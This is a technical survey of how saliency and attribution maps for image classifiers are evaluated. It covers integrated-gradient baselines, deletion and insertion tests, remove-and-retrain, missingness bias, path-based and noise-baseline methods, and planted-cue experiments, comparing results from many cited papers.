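The three-pixel classifier from the previous section, f = 2a + b − c, shows what can go wrong. For the image (0, 1, 0.5), IG with a black baseline ranks the pixels b, a, c, while IG with a white baseline ranks them c, b, a. Here are the average scores over the three deletion steps, where lower is better:

| Map | Deleting to black | Deleting to white |
|---|---|---|
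| IG, black baseline | −0.33 | 1.67 |
| IG, white baseline | 0.33 | 0.67 |

Each map does best on the test that uses its own baseline. The same happens with any linear classifier. Replacing a pixel changes the classifier's score by a fixed amount, regardless of which other pixels have been replaced, so the best order starts with the pixels that lower the score most. IG ranks pixels in this order when it uses the same baseline as the test.

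Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2024) prove in *Back to the Baseline* that when the test sets removed pixels to zero, the best possible maps for a linear model are gradient times input, IG with a zero baseline, occlusion, and RISE, which averages class scores over many random masks. They conclude that the plain gradient and SmoothGrad are optimal when the test instead adds random noise between 0 and 1.

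The noise result has a sign error. Noise between 0 and 1 brightens a pixel by 0.5 on average, which raises the score if the pixel's weight is positive. In the three-pixel example, deleting pixels in plain-gradient order gives an average of 1.67, and the reverse order gives 0.67. The plain gradient would be optimal if the noise darkened pixels. The main point still holds, because the effect of added noise depends on a pixel's weight, not its value. The order that scores best in a test with noise therefore differs from the one that scores best in a test with zeros, even for a model this simple.

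### Rankings on real networks

Picard and colleagues then tested more than 15 attribution methods on a ResNet50, a convolutional network, with photographs from ImageNet. They used 14,000 maps and 11 baselines, including zero, the average colour of the dataset, the average colour of the image, a random colour, two kinds of noise, and shuffled pixels. Deletion ranked the methods very differently depending on the baseline, so a researcher could make a favoured method look good by choosing a baseline that suited it. Deletion was just as unreliable in an experiment with nine baselines and 6,000 maps on a vision transformer (ViT), a network that cuts the image into patches and processes them as units called tokens.

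Stassin, Englebert and colleagues measured this disagreement in *An Experimental Investigation into the Evaluation of Explainability Methods for Computer Vision*. They compared the rankings from different baselines using Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical rankings and around 0 for unrelated ones. For deletion on a ResNet-50, some pairs of baselines had a τ below 0.2. When the test removed square patches instead of scattered pixels, the values were above 0.85. This suggests that much of the disagreement comes from how removing scattered pixels changes the image. However, both versions ranked a random map well on that network.

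On the ResNet50, Picard and colleagues found that insertion rankings changed much less with the baseline than deletion rankings did. But about 80 per cent of the insertion score came from images that were out of distribution for the network, while about 80 per cent of the deletion score came from images that were still in distribution. They measured this by comparing the network's internal features for each altered image with those of the nearest training image.

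They attribute insertion's stability to its starting image, which is entirely baseline. The methods that score best are those that restore an image familiar to the network in the fewest steps, so a consistent ranking may reflect how quickly a map makes the picture recognisable. Insertion was also somewhat less stable on the ViT.

*Making Sense of Dependence* (2022) prefers deletion because most of its score comes from images close to the original. But *Reliable Evaluation of Attribution Maps in CNNs* (Nieradzik, Stephani and Keuper, 2024) found that deletion often fails to rank a map of random numbers last, as a reliable test should. Across 15 combinations of dataset and network, the random map's average deletion score was 0.302, slightly better than Grad-CAM's 0.310 (lower is better). Deletion put the random map last in only 2 of the 15 cases. Insertion did so in 11, and in 12 when it started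 from a blurred photograph instead of a black image.

A random map can score well in deletion, probably because black dots scattered across a photograph disrupt the network's classification wherever they fall, and this disruption improves the map's score. In insertion, scattered pixels restore very little of the image, so a random map scores badly.

Nieradzik and colleagues propose changing every pixel by only one brightness step out of 255, in the direction that most harms the prediction, and then undoing the changes in order of attribution. This test ranked the random map last in all 15 cases, and SmoothGrad and the plain gradient at the top on all three datasets. The high ranking of these two methods is a little suspect, because the test itself uses the gradient to choose its changes.

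Combining scores does not solve the problem either. *Negative Flux Aggregation to Estimate Feature Attributions* (2023) runs both tests with a black and a blurred baseline and reports the average, which hides any disagreement between the two. DiffID seemed more stable in earlier work, but Picard and colleagues tried 12 methods and 10 baselines and found that it also depended on the baseline. They think the earlier work left out the baselines that remove the most information. Stassin and colleagues recommend testing with several baselines, and it seems best to report each result separately.

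### The search for a neutral baseline

Picard and colleagues want a baseline that removes information about the class without producing images unlike the network's training data. They measured removal by how far the logits fell. None of the usual baselines did both well, because the more information a baseline removed, the further it pushed images out of distribution. Most also weren't neutral, and the ResNet50 often confidently assigned a class to an image that contained nothing but the baseline.

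Filling the gaps with realistic content from a generative model fails in the cases where a map would be most useful. For the wolf classifier that relied on snow, a faithful map marks the snow. The test removes it, but the generative model fills the gap with more snow, so the score hardly changes and the faithful map gets a bad result. Picard and colleagues conclude that the baseline should not depend on the photograph.

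They think the baseline should depend on the network instead. They propose searching for an image that makes every value in the network's second-to-last layer zero, so that the last layer receives no information. The search keeps the average strength of coarse and fine patterns in natural images and changes only how those patterns line up. The resulting images looked very different from one network to another, and they gave a better trade-off than the usual baselines.

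This is a sensible idea, but the evidence for it is limited. A baseline with all-zero features can't be very far from the nearest training image by this measure, so the good result is partly due to how the baseline is constructed. The search also makes the complete baseline image neutral, but most images used in deletion are part baseline and part photograph. Finally, a better trade-off does not show that the resulting ranking of methods is correct.

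### Retraining the network

An older response was to train the network on images with pixels removed. *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (Hooker, Erhan and colleagues, 2018) introduced ROAR, short for "remove and retrain". ROAR replaces the highest-scoring pixels in every training and test image with the average colour, trains a new network from scratch on the altered images, and measures its accuracy. Accuracy should fall sharply if the map is good.

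Replacing a random 90 per cent of the pixels in each ImageNet image shows why retraining might be necessary. A ResNet-50's accuracy fell from 76.68 per cent to 0.5 per cent without retraining, but was 63.53 per cent after retraining. Most of the information needed for classification was still there, so the drop without retraining came mostly from the images' unfamiliar appearance.

On ImageNet and two other datasets, the plain gradient and IG did worse than choosing pixels at random, and SmoothGrad didn't help. Two variants of SmoothGrad, which average the squares of the noisy gradients or take their variance, did far better than random. IG used a black baseline while the test filled in the average colour, which may have put IG at a disadvantage, but that can't fully explain the results, since the plain gradient has no baseline and also did badly.

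ROAR can misjudge a map because it tests a different network from the one that produced the map. Suppose a classifier relies entirely on a watermark, and the photographs also show the object clearly. A faithful map marks the watermark. Once ROAR removes the watermark, the new network learns to recognise the object instead, so accuracy stays high and the faithful map gets a bad score. This can happen whenever features are correlated and one can replace another.

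Hooker and colleagues acknowledged the problem. In an artificial dataset with 16 features, 4 of them informative, they showed that accuracy may not fall until all the redundant informative features are gone. They recommend removing pixels at several levels and looking for a sudden drop in accuracy. Such a drop can reveal that redundant features exist, but not which of them the original network used.

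The shape of the removed area can also reveal the image's class. *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* (Rong, Leemann and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a classifier that decides whether an object is on the left or the right. Removing the pixels marked by a good map removes the object, but a network retrained on the altered images can still classify them correctly from the position of the hole. The paper's alternative, ROAD, estimates each missing pixel from its neighbours and adds a little noise, which makes the hole harder to detect. It doesn't retrain the network, which reduces computation by up to 99 per cent.

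Blurry maps score better on both ROAR and ROAD. Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, blurred finished attribution maps without using the network or the photograph. Blurring a map cannot add information about the network, but it improved the ROAR result in 76 of 81 comparisons and the ROAD result in 78 of 81. Removing a solid block of pixels lowers accuracy more than removing scattered pixels. On a dataset of bird photographs, the retrained network's accuracy was 71 per cent after a random half of the pixels was removed, and 28 per cent after a random rectangle of the same area was removed.

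Hooker and colleagues noticed that the two successful methods in the ROAR experiment seemed to remove whole objects, while the others removed pixels spread across the image. Some of the two methods' success may have come from the shape of what they removed.

### Missingness bias

A network trained without blacked-out patches may treat them as part of the picture. Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022), in *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, call this missingness bias. When they blacked out random patches of ImageNet photographs, a ResNet-50 increasingly predicted "maze", "crossword puzzle" and "carton", which are reasonable descriptions of a grid of black squares. The predictions changed quickly even when the least important patches were removed first, and once a quarter of the image was missing, they were largely unrelated to what remained.

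The bias affects both the maps and the tests. Jain and colleagues made LIME maps for the ResNet-50 with eight different fill colours, and the patches ranked most important agreed across colours only slightly more than those in random maps. They then removed the top patches to see how fast the prediction changed. In this test, the network's own LIME maps did no better than maps made for another network or random maps.

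Removal is cleaner with a ViT because the tester can drop the tokens for the missing patches. With this method, Jain and colleagues found that predictions stayed related to the image, and the ViT's own LIME maps clearly beat the others. Its maps also no longer depended on a fill colour, since none was used. Training the ResNet-50 on images with half their patches missing also fixed the test, but this helps only if people will use the retrained network.

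Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026), in *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, try a correction called MCal that needs much less computation. It leaves the network unchanged and replaces its logits z with Wz + b. MCal fits W and b on pairs of complete and partly blacked-out images, so that the adjusted prediction for the blacked-out image matches the original prediction for the complete one. It fits a separate W and b for each amount of missing area.

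The bias measure compares how often the network predicted each class before and after pixels were removed, with zero meaning no change. On chest X-rays, MCal reduced the bias from 0.170 to 0.0088, compared with 0.0267 after retraining. Retraining did better on brain MRI scans, reducing the bias to 0.00067. On the brain scans, LIME and SHAP also picked patches that better preserved the original prediction when the network used MCal.

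MCal's goal is debatable, though. If the black patches cover a tumour, the network perhaps ought to change its prediction to "healthy", but MCal learns to restore "tumour". Matching the overall class frequencies does not show that each prediction follows from the visible pixels. The method also needs more data as the number of classes grows. For ImageNet's 1,000 classes, W and b would contain about a million numbers, and Sridhar and colleagues warn of overfitting in such cases.

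### A test on breast MRI

Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026), in *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, studied several of these problems together, using a transformer that classified breast MRI scans as "no lesion", "benign" or "malignant". They compared seven attribution methods on 116 test scans, with four ways of removing patches. Three filled the patch with black, white or the darkest value in the scan. The fourth, attention masking, stopped the transformer from using the patch.

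These are some of the deletion scores, where lower is better:

| Map | Black | Darkest value | White | Attention masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.355 | 0.476 | 0.409 | 0.512 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.347 | 0.323 | 0.332 | 0.336 |
| Gradient Attention Rollout | 0.346 | 0.327 | 0.342 | 0.336 |
| Grad-SAM | 0.352 | 0.377 | 0.373 | 0.412 |
| HiResCAM | 0.358 | 0.388 | 0.383 | 0.417 |

With black patches, the random map scores about as well as any other, and it beats HiResCAM, a more detailed variant of Grad-CAM. With attention masking, every method in the table clearly beats the random map. The black patches were darker than anything in the test scans, so the network was probably reacting mostly to the black itself.

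Poolpol and colleagues emphasise that the ranking changes with the method of removal. The evidence for this is weak at the top of the table, where the confidence intervals for Grad-CAM and Gradient Attention Rollout overlap in every column. (Gradient Attention Rollout traces how strongly patches influence one another through the layers, weighted by the gradient for the class.) The gap between real maps and the random one changes much more, and this change is more convincing.

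Poolpol and colleagues also found that a fair comparison has to account for whether a method makes one map for the whole prediction or a separate map for each class. Much of Grad-CAM's advantage came from having a separate map for each class. When they averaged its maps over the three classes, its deletion score under attention masking rose from 0.336 to 0.475, not far from the random map's 0.512.

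The tester also has to decide whether to track the predicted class or the true one. Poolpol and colleagues list this choice among those that can affect the result, but they don't report separate scores for the two classes. The choice could matter a great deal here, because the classifier's accuracy was only 0.57, which means it got about 50 of the 116 scans wrong. If it calls a malignant scan benign, tracking the score for "benign" tests whether the map marks the pixels that led to the mistake, while tracking "malignant" tests whether it marks the evidence that the classifier gave too little weight. Deleting the pixels that led to the mistake could raise the score for "malignant", which would count against a map that had correctly explained the prediction.

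Nieradzik and colleagues track the true class, while Sridhar and colleagues track the predicted class. Either can make sense, but the test should track the same class that the map explains.

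## Comparing baselines on real images

Every removal test needs its own baseline, so these tests are not a neutral way to decide which baseline makes the best maps. But comparisons on real photographs do show how much a method's results depend on the baseline, and they also test many newer methods meant to reduce that dependence.

### What each baseline hides

Integrated gradients (IG) multiplies each pixel's average slope by the difference between the pixel's value and its baseline value. The table gives the size of that difference for pixels in a smooth part of a photograph, with pixel values ranging from 0 (black) to 1 (white).

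| Baseline | Black pixel | Mid-grey pixel | White pixel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Farthest image | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Blurred copy | about 0 | about 0 | about 0 |
| Uniform noise (average) | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.5 |

A constant-colour baseline represents missing pixels by painting them that colour. Pixels that contrast with the colour therefore tend to get more attribution, while those that match it get little or none. In *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines*, a black-baseline map for a goldfinch highlighted the green background. The network may have used the background, but a black baseline also tends to give brighter pixels more attribution, and the map alone isn't enough to distinguish between these explanations.

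Some researchers still defend the black baseline. In *The Neglected Baseline in Model Interpretation*, Cui and Fan (2026) argue that people and models both interpret a picture from its pixel values, with zero as the implicit reference, much as people judge a car's speed against a stationary road. This argument is weak, because zero means black only by convention. They also point out that an object detector still outputs boxes and class scores for an all-black picture, so black is not neutral for the network. They therefore treat those outputs as the reference.

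The farthest image represents missing pixels by replacing every value with black or white, whichever is farther away. Very dark and very bright pixels therefore get the most weight. Mid-tones are a problem because two neighbouring pixels with values of 0.49 and 0.51 look alike but have baselines of 1 and 0. This creates a sharp edge in the baseline where the photograph has none.

A blurred baseline removes fine detail but keeps broad areas of colour, which matches how people think of an unclear picture. However, it is a poor choice for checking whether a classifier relies on the background. Blurring hardly changes a field of snow or a clear sky, so IG gives the area almost no attribution even if the network relies heavily on its colour. The user also has to choose the strength of the blur.

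Uniform noise gives each pixel an independent random value from the full range, so any colour can represent a missing pixel. On average, the noise is twice as far from black and white pixels as from mid-grey ones, so the map favours black and white pixels over mid-greys. With a single noise image, pixels that happen to match the noise leave scattered gaps in the map. Averaging over many noise images fills these gaps.

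"Gaussian noise" can mean two different baselines. Sturmfels and colleagues centre the noise on the photograph, so each pixel's baseline is its own value plus noise. If the noise is weak, the object stays visible in the baseline and the class score may barely change, leaving little difference to attribute to the pixels. Kavak and Wachinger (2026), in *Do Feature Attributions Need Generative Flows?*, draw the noise independently of the photograph and clip it at black and white. With their settings, about 16 per cent of the values are exactly black and another 16 per cent exactly white. One draw therefore matches, and so hides, roughly a sixth of the values in a pure black object, but 16 draws are very unlikely to all hide the same pixel.

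Using training images as baselines treats a missing pixel as one that could have any value found at that position in the training data. The map then gives more credit to what is unusual about the photograph and less to what it shares with the rest of the dataset. This is often sensible. For example, a camera's date stamp that looks the same in every training picture gets no credit, and it cannot help tell the classes apart. But the images between the baseline and the photograph are blends of the two, so they also contain objects from the training image.

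### An early comparison without a winner

Sturmfels and colleagues compared these baselines on Inception V4, an ImageNet classifier with more than 80 per cent accuracy. They made maps for 1,000 photographs it had classified correctly, then removed the highest-scoring pixels step by step and tracked the logit of the true class as a fraction of its original value. In one version of the test they replaced the removed pixels with average values, and in another with a blurred copy of the photograph. They used random maps as a control.

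Training images and uniform noise did better than most of the other baselines in both versions of the test. The blurred baseline did equally well when the test also removed pixels by blurring them, as expected, because the test favours maps made with the same baseline it uses to remove pixels.

The researchers worried that removing single pixels was a poor test, because a missing pixel's neighbours reveal most of its value. So they tried removing a whole box centred on each map's centre of mass. In this test, the baselines did about equally well, and only slightly better than random maps. This is probably because photographers put the object in the middle of the image. A random map's centre of mass is also in the middle, so its box covers the object too.

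Sturmfels and colleagues did not name a best baseline, for several reasons. They used 500 samples for every method, but a constant colour needs fewer samples than a random baseline to give a stable map. They chose the strengths of the blur and the noise somewhat arbitrarily. They also suspected that uniform noise would do even better if the test replaced pixels with uniform noise. Finally, the altered photographs are unlike anything in the training data, although the same is true of the blended images that IG uses.

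Sturmfels and colleagues did not think other tests would settle the comparison. In one popular check, a method fails if its maps for a trained network look like its maps for a network with random weights. They built a dataset of digits that makes this check give the wrong answer, scattering noise over each picture and using the brightness of the noise to encode the label. A trained network was right more than 99 per cent of the time and a random one did no better than guessing, yet expected gradients, which averages IG over training images, gave similar-looking maps for both. The trained network's map was spread out because the noise that encoded the label was scattered over the picture.

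The experiment also left out every misclassified photograph, as did Kavak and Wachinger's. A baseline that does well in these comparisons can help explain correct predictions, but it may not explain mistakes as well, because the evidence for the wrong class may lie in different pixels.

### How much the score moves

The more recent *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* measures the effect with DiffID, a score where higher is better. It tested three methods on 500 ImageNet photographs and a ResNet18. The baselines were an all-zero image, the average colour and a blurred copy of the photograph.

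| Method | Zero | Average colour | Blur | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IG | 0.156 | 0.272 | 0.304 | 0.147 |
| Guided IG | 0.254 | 0.332 | 0.288 | 0.078 |
| Spectral IG | 0.345 | 0.325 | 0.314 | 0.032 |

Plain IG nearly doubles its score when a blurred copy replaces the zero image. The other two methods, which take a different path from the baseline to the photograph, vary less, but the ranking of the three methods differs in every column. Spectral IG comes first with the zero and blur baselines, and Guided IG comes first with the average colour. Plain IG is last in the first two columns and second in the third.

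Papers on new methods usually compare them with IG on a black baseline, which makes the new methods look much better in this table. Spectral IG leads plain IG by 0.189 when both start from zero, but by only 0.010 when both start from a blurred copy. Giving plain IG the blurred baseline closes 78 per cent of the gap to Spectral IG's best score. These figures come from a single network, and DiffID depends on how the test removes pixels, so the exact percentages don't mean much. Still, a reported improvement over IG is hard to interpret without knowing which baseline IG used.

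### New paths from the same baseline

Blur IG, Guided IG and Spectral IG all replace the straight line from baseline to photograph:

- Blur IG starts from a heavily blurred copy and sharpens it gradually.
- Guided IG changes only some of the pixels at each step, starting with those that have the smallest slopes. The aim is to avoid regions where the slopes are large and erratic.
- Spectral IG splits the difference between photograph and baseline into simple layers with a standard technique, the singular value decomposition. It fades in the strongest layers first, which in natural photographs usually hold the broad structure, and adds fine texture and noise later.

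Changing the path cannot do everything that changing the baseline can, and Kavak and Wachinger set out the limits. Completeness fixes the total attribution whatever the path, so any extra credit that a curved path gives to one pixel must come from others. If the pixels do not interact, the path makes no difference. For the three-pixel classifier f = 2a + b − c, all paths from black give the same map and all paths from white give a single opposing map, so changing the path does not change the disagreement between the two baselines.

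Spectral IG can give credit to a pixel whose final value equals its baseline value, because its path can move the pixel away from that value and back. Guided IG gives such a pixel no credit, because it moves each pixel only between its baseline and final values. In a patch of three white pixels and one black pixel, with a black baseline, Spectral IG's strongest layer brightens all four pixels, and the second layer then darkens the black one again. With the paper's settings, the black pixel rises to about 0.41 before it returns to zero. It gets credit if the network's slope for that pixel differs between the way up and the way down.

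On ImageNet with a ResNet18, *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* gives a DiffID of 0.342 for Spectral IG, 0.312 for Blur IG, 0.251 for Guided IG and 0.159 for IG with a black baseline. Most of Blur IG's advantage over plain IG may come from where the path starts rather than from its shape, because plain IG with a blurred baseline and a straight path scored 0.304 in the smaller test above. This comparison is rough, since the two tests used different samples and possibly different amounts of blur.

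Spectral IG is less sensitive to the baseline than IG and takes only about 16 per cent longer. However, its results depend on a new setting, which controls how much the layers overlap as they fade in. On a dataset of pet photographs, its DiffID was 0.521 at the recommended value of 0.4, but fell to 0.363 at 0.6, below the 0.379 of plain IG.

### Sampled baselines and generative flows

Other recent methods build the path with an image generator. The generator runs backwards from the photograph to a picture of noise, which serves as the baseline, and the intermediate pictures form the path. Supporters hope that these pictures are closer to the classifier's usual inputs than the darkened photographs on a path from a black baseline. These methods require training and running a large extra network.

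Such a method replaces both the black baseline and the straight line. Kavak and Wachinger separated these two changes in a series of controlled steps. They used three datasets, two classifiers and nine measures, with one diffusion model and one flow-matching model (PixelDiT) as generators. For each generator, this gave 48 comparisons per step.

They first kept the generator's noise baseline but replaced the curved path from it to the photograph with a straight line. With the diffusion model, the straight line did significantly better in 33 comparisons and worse in 3. With PixelDiT, it did better in 10 and worse in 13, so the curved path did slightly better, mainly on one measure.

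Next they shuffled the noise baselines, so that each photograph got one made for a different photograph. This improved the deletion score for every combination of dataset, classifier and generator. If the match between photograph and baseline mattered, shuffling should have made the score worse.

They then dropped the generator and drew one baseline at random from Gaussian noise. For the diffusion model, this did better than the full generative method in 40 comparisons and worse in none. For PixelDiT, it did better in 23 and worse in 5.

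Averaging over 16 random baselines worked best of all. It ranked first among 15 methods on seven of the nine measures. It also clearly beat averaging over 16 different paths from one random baseline, at the same computing cost. These are some of the average results:

| Method | Deletion (lower is better) | Insertion (higher is better) | Similarity of maps for different classes (lower is better) |
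|---|---|---|---|
| IG, black baseline | 0.264 | 0.277 | 0.612 |
| Guided IG | 0.227 | 0.261 | 0.612 |
| Blur IG | 0.203 | 0.302 | 0.530 |
| Expected gradients | 0.174 | 0.372 | 0.478 |
| PixelDiT path | 0.136 | 0.335 | 0.585 |
| IG, one noise baseline | 0.127 | 0.347 | 0.527 |
| IG, 16 noise baselines | 0.090 | 0.458 | 0.400 |

The deletion and insertion tests give the noise baselines an advantage over black. The tests filled missing pixels with the average colour of the training images, which for ImageNet is close to mid-grey, and the noise baselines also average out to mid-grey. For a linear classifier, averaging IG over such noise gives the map for a mid-grey baseline, which is very nearly the best possible map for these tests.

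This can't explain all the results. Expected gradients also has an average baseline close to the fill colour, but it scored worse than a single noise picture on deletion, though better on insertion. The noise baselines also did well in the last column, which involves no removal and measures how similar the map for the true class is to the map for another class chosen at random. The stepwise comparisons with the generators also look sound, because those baselines were noise too.

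A separate experiment in *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* supports this. It includes two methods that use a generative model to construct the path but start from a black image. On ImageNet with a ResNet18, they had DiffID scores of 0.150 and 0.160, compared with 0.159 for plain IG, so changing the path while keeping the black baseline gave practically no improvement.

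DiffIG, one of the generative methods, also shows that a test can exaggerate a method's performance. DiffIG steers its paths with a model trained to predict almost the same insertion-minus-deletion score that DiffIG's developers use to evaluate it. However, Kavak and Wachinger note that in the developers' own experiments, DiffIG kept 96 to 99 per cent of the best score without this steering.

Noise baselines seem the most practical of these fixes, at least when the user can run 16 times the computation. But a user who chooses them is still defining a "missing" pixel as one whose value is random and independent of its neighbours. Someone who uses training images as baselines defines "missing" differently and will get different maps.

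### Neutral predictions instead of neutral pictures

Some researchers prefer to use the classifier itself to define a neutral input. In *Guidelines for the Choice of the Baseline in XAI Attribution Methods*, Morasso, Dolci and colleagues (2025) look for baselines on the decision boundary, where the classifier scores competing classes equally. Their algorithm first finds points on the boundary and then picks one for each input.

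The main advantage of a baseline on the decision boundary is that the sign of an attribution becomes easier to interpret. For example, a classifier might separate healthy people from Alzheimer's patients using the volume of the hippocampus and other measurements. A positive score for "healthy" should then mean that the person's hippocampal volume moved the classifier's output away from the boundary and towards "healthy". A baseline of zero would instead compare the person with somebody who has no hippocampus.

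Morasso and colleagues tested the idea only on low-dimensional synthetic data, and it seems unlikely to work on photographs without modification. Because tiny changes can push a photograph across a decision boundary, the nearest boundary point may differ from the photograph by little more than faint speckle, in which case the map would show the speckle. With 1,000 classes, the user must also decide which boundary to use.

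*FRInGe* applies a related idea to ImageNet. It sets a series of target predictions, from the classifier's prediction for the original photograph to equal probability for all 1,000 classes, and alters the photograph step by step so that the classifier's output follows these targets. It then adds up the gradients along the way, as IG does.

The plan uses information geometry, which treats probability distributions as points in a curved space. Taking the square root of each probability places every prediction on a sphere, and the plan follows the shortest arc between two predictions. With two classes, halfway along the arc from near certainty to 50:50, the probability of the likelier class is about 85 per cent, compared with 75 per cent on a straight line.

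The evaluation compared *FRInGe* with ten other methods on six networks. *FRInGe* had the highest average on five of them in a version of the insertion test that also checks whether the size of the attributions matches the changes in confidence. However, its lead over Blur IG on a ResNet18 (0.597 to 0.577) was within the margin of error. Blur IG did better on the ordinary insertion test, scoring 0.758 to *FRInGe*'s 0.709 on Inception-v3. The tests removed pixels by blurring them, which probably helped Blur IG.

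*FRInGe* replaces the choice of colour with several others. The user sets a limit on how far the pixels may move at each step and how smooth the changes must be, and the results are quite sensitive to both. Without the smoothness rule, the method could reach an even prediction by adding speckle, but the rule makes the final picture depend on an outside assumption about what a natural change looks like. The process may also stop before the prediction is even, in which case the map explains the difference from that stopping point. The developers tuned the settings for each network partly on insertion and deletion scores, so the settings still depend on a choice of removal baseline.

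### A baseline inside the network

A baseline can also be a set of feature maps, the grids that record where a convolutional layer has detected each pattern. *Visual-TCAV* (De Santis, Campi and colleagues, 2024) applies IG to these maps, with a baseline of all zeros, to estimate how much a concept such as "striped" contributed to a prediction such as "zebra".

Zero has a more natural meaning in feature maps than in pixels. In a typical layer whose output passes through a ReLU, zero means that the network has not detected the pattern. A black stripe can produce a strong response in the feature maps, so its colour no longer keeps it out of the attribution map.

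A baseline of all-zero feature maps replaces the blind spot for colours with one for absent patterns. If a network classifies an animal as a horse partly because it detects no stripes, the stripe detector's output is zero, the same as the baseline, so it receives no attribution. The user must also choose a layer, and the distribution of attribution can differ between layers even though completeness holds at each one. Photographs may never produce feature maps that are zero everywhere, so this baseline can be as far from the later layers' usual inputs as a black square is from the whole network's.

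### Taking out the colour difference

Myana, Jha and Wu (2026), in *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution*, keep the black baseline and the straight line but change how the credit is shared. At each step along the line, their method (ERIG) takes the change in the class score and divides it among the pixels by weight. A pixel's weight depends on its squared slope g²:

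weight of pixel i = exp(gᵢ²/τ) ÷ the sum of exp(g²/τ) over all pixels

The setting τ controls how evenly the credit spreads, and Myana and colleagues recommend τ = 3. The formula no longer contains the difference between a pixel and its baseline, so a black pixel can get credit even with a black baseline.

For the three-pixel classifier f = 2a + b − c, the squared slopes are 4, 1 and 1, which gives weights of 0.576, 0.212 and 0.212.

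| Baseline | a | b | c | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 0.288 | 0.106 | 0.106 | 0.5 |
| White | −0.864 | −0.318 | −0.318 | −1.5 |
| Mid-grey | −0.288 | −0.106 | −0.106 | −0.5 |

Pixel a now has the largest score in every row, whereas IG with a black baseline gave it zero. But b and c always get the same score, although one counts for the class and the other against it. Worse, a fourth pixel that the classifier ignored completely would still get 0.066 of the 0.5 points with a black baseline, because its slope would be zero and exp(0) is 1. IG always gives unused pixels a score of zero, and a person who wants to know whether a classifier uses the background needs that guarantee.

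ERIG's strongest results are on stability, where it beat the next-best method by a factor of about 47 on average. But a map that gave every pixel nearly the same score would also be very stable, and Myana and colleagues warn that low noise does not guarantee a faithful map. On insertion, deletion and a related test, ERIG's average lead was only 0.44 per cent.

They also tried ERIG with twelve baselines on two networks, a ResNet101 and a transformer called EVA-02. All the constant colours gave similar insertion and deletion scores, within 4 per cent of their average on the ResNet101 and within 0.7 per cent on EVA-02, as expected once the colour difference is gone. The choice of colour still matters for plain IG, whose DiffID rose from 0.156 to 0.272 when the average colour replaced zero as the baseline.

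The effect of noise baselines varied between classifiers. Myana and colleagues measured how well the highlighted area overlapped with the object. On EVA-02, replacing a black baseline with Gaussian noise cut the overlap from 0.132 to 0.032. On the ResNet101, the same change made almost no difference (0.162 to 0.158), and uniform noise gave the best overlap of all twelve baselines. More overlap does not make a map more faithful, but the difference between the two networks suggests that a baseline that works well on one classifier needs to be tested again on another.

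## Experiments with planted cues

Researchers can plant a cue in the training images so that they have a known answer to check maps against. They add a mark to the images of one class, such as a hospital tag in the corner of an X-ray, and train a classifier on the modified dataset. If the classifier learns to rely on the tag, a faithful map of a tagged X-ray should highlight it.

The classifier may recognise the class without using the tag, in which case a map that leaves the tag dark is correct. A method that highlights conspicuous features may also mark a white tag on a dark X-ray whether or not the classifier uses it. To rule this out, the experiment needs a second classifier that is given images with the same tags but does not rely on them.

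### Birds on sky and dogs in bamboo

In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) pasted every bird in a dataset onto a photograph of the sky and every dog onto a bamboo forest, then trained a small convolutional network to tell birds from dogs. The network then sorted animal-free pictures of sky and bamboo with 97 per cent accuracy, so it had clearly learned the backgrounds.

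The experiment compared maps from 15 methods with an ideal map that gives all the attribution to the background and none to the animal. Similarity was measured with structural similarity (SSIM), which is 1 for identical images and close to 0 for unrelated ones. Thirteen methods scored between 0.44 and 0.70, with IG at 0.70 and expected gradients at 0.63. The other two, the variants of SmoothGrad that did best in the ROAR retraining test, scored below 0.08.

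In a second comparison, every method scored between 0.78 and 0.98, and Adebayo and colleagues concluded that the maps identify the background bug. But they built the target from each method's own map of the empty background, so a high score mostly means that the method treated the same background the same way twice. A plain edge detector would probably have scored well too. The first comparison is better evidence, and it supports the conclusion for most methods.

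It is also uncertain which pixels an ideal map should highlight. In *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021) trained a network on the same dataset and found that it was highly accurate on the animals alone, on the backgrounds alone, and on both together. They add that a background with a dog cut out still shows the dog's outline. If the original network also used the animals, a faithful map would have highlighted them and scored lower as a result.

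The maps gave almost no sign of mislabelled training data. Adebayo and colleagues flipped 10 per cent of the training labels, then compared the map of a mislabelled picture with the map of the same picture from a network trained on its correct label. The SSIM between the two was 0.73 to 0.99, depending on the method. This isn't very surprising, because a photograph of a dog contains the same dog whatever its label, and a map shows where the evidence is but not whether the network links it to the correct label.

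### Bird photographs with random labels

Zhou and colleagues designed their experiment so that the network has to use the cue. They took photographs of pairs of bird species and reassigned the labels at random, so the bird no longer predicted the label. Then they altered every picture in one of the two new classes with a watermark, a blurred border, a darkened centre, a stripe of shifted colour or a stripe of random pixels. A network that uses only the bird would have an expected accuracy of 50 per cent, so one with more than 95 per cent must get nearly all of its accuracy from the altered area.

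Of 100 networks, 70 exceeded 95 per cent accuracy. For these, Zhou and colleagues calculated how much of each map's total attribution, ignoring signs, fell in the altered area. The share should have been close to 100 per cent, but no method achieved that consistently. The best method, a version of SHAP that used the test images as baselines, averaged 69 per cent when the altered area covered 40 per cent of the image. A random map would have scored 40 per cent.

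This measure can give a low score to a map that clearly highlights the cue, because faint noise over a large area adds up. Suppose a watermark covers 5 per cent of a picture and each of its pixels gets ten times the attribution of a pixel elsewhere. The watermark would stand out on the map, but it would receive only 34 per cent of the total attribution.

Some of the other results are harder to justify. A network must rely more on the altered area as its accuracy rises during training, so that area's share of the attribution should rise too. It rose steadily only for SHAP with watermarks, and elsewhere the trend was weak or noisy. The maps were also often worse for pictures without the watermark, even though the network recognises that class by the watermark's absence. Methods such as LIME can hide a watermark to test its effect, but they have no easy way to add one to an unmarked picture.

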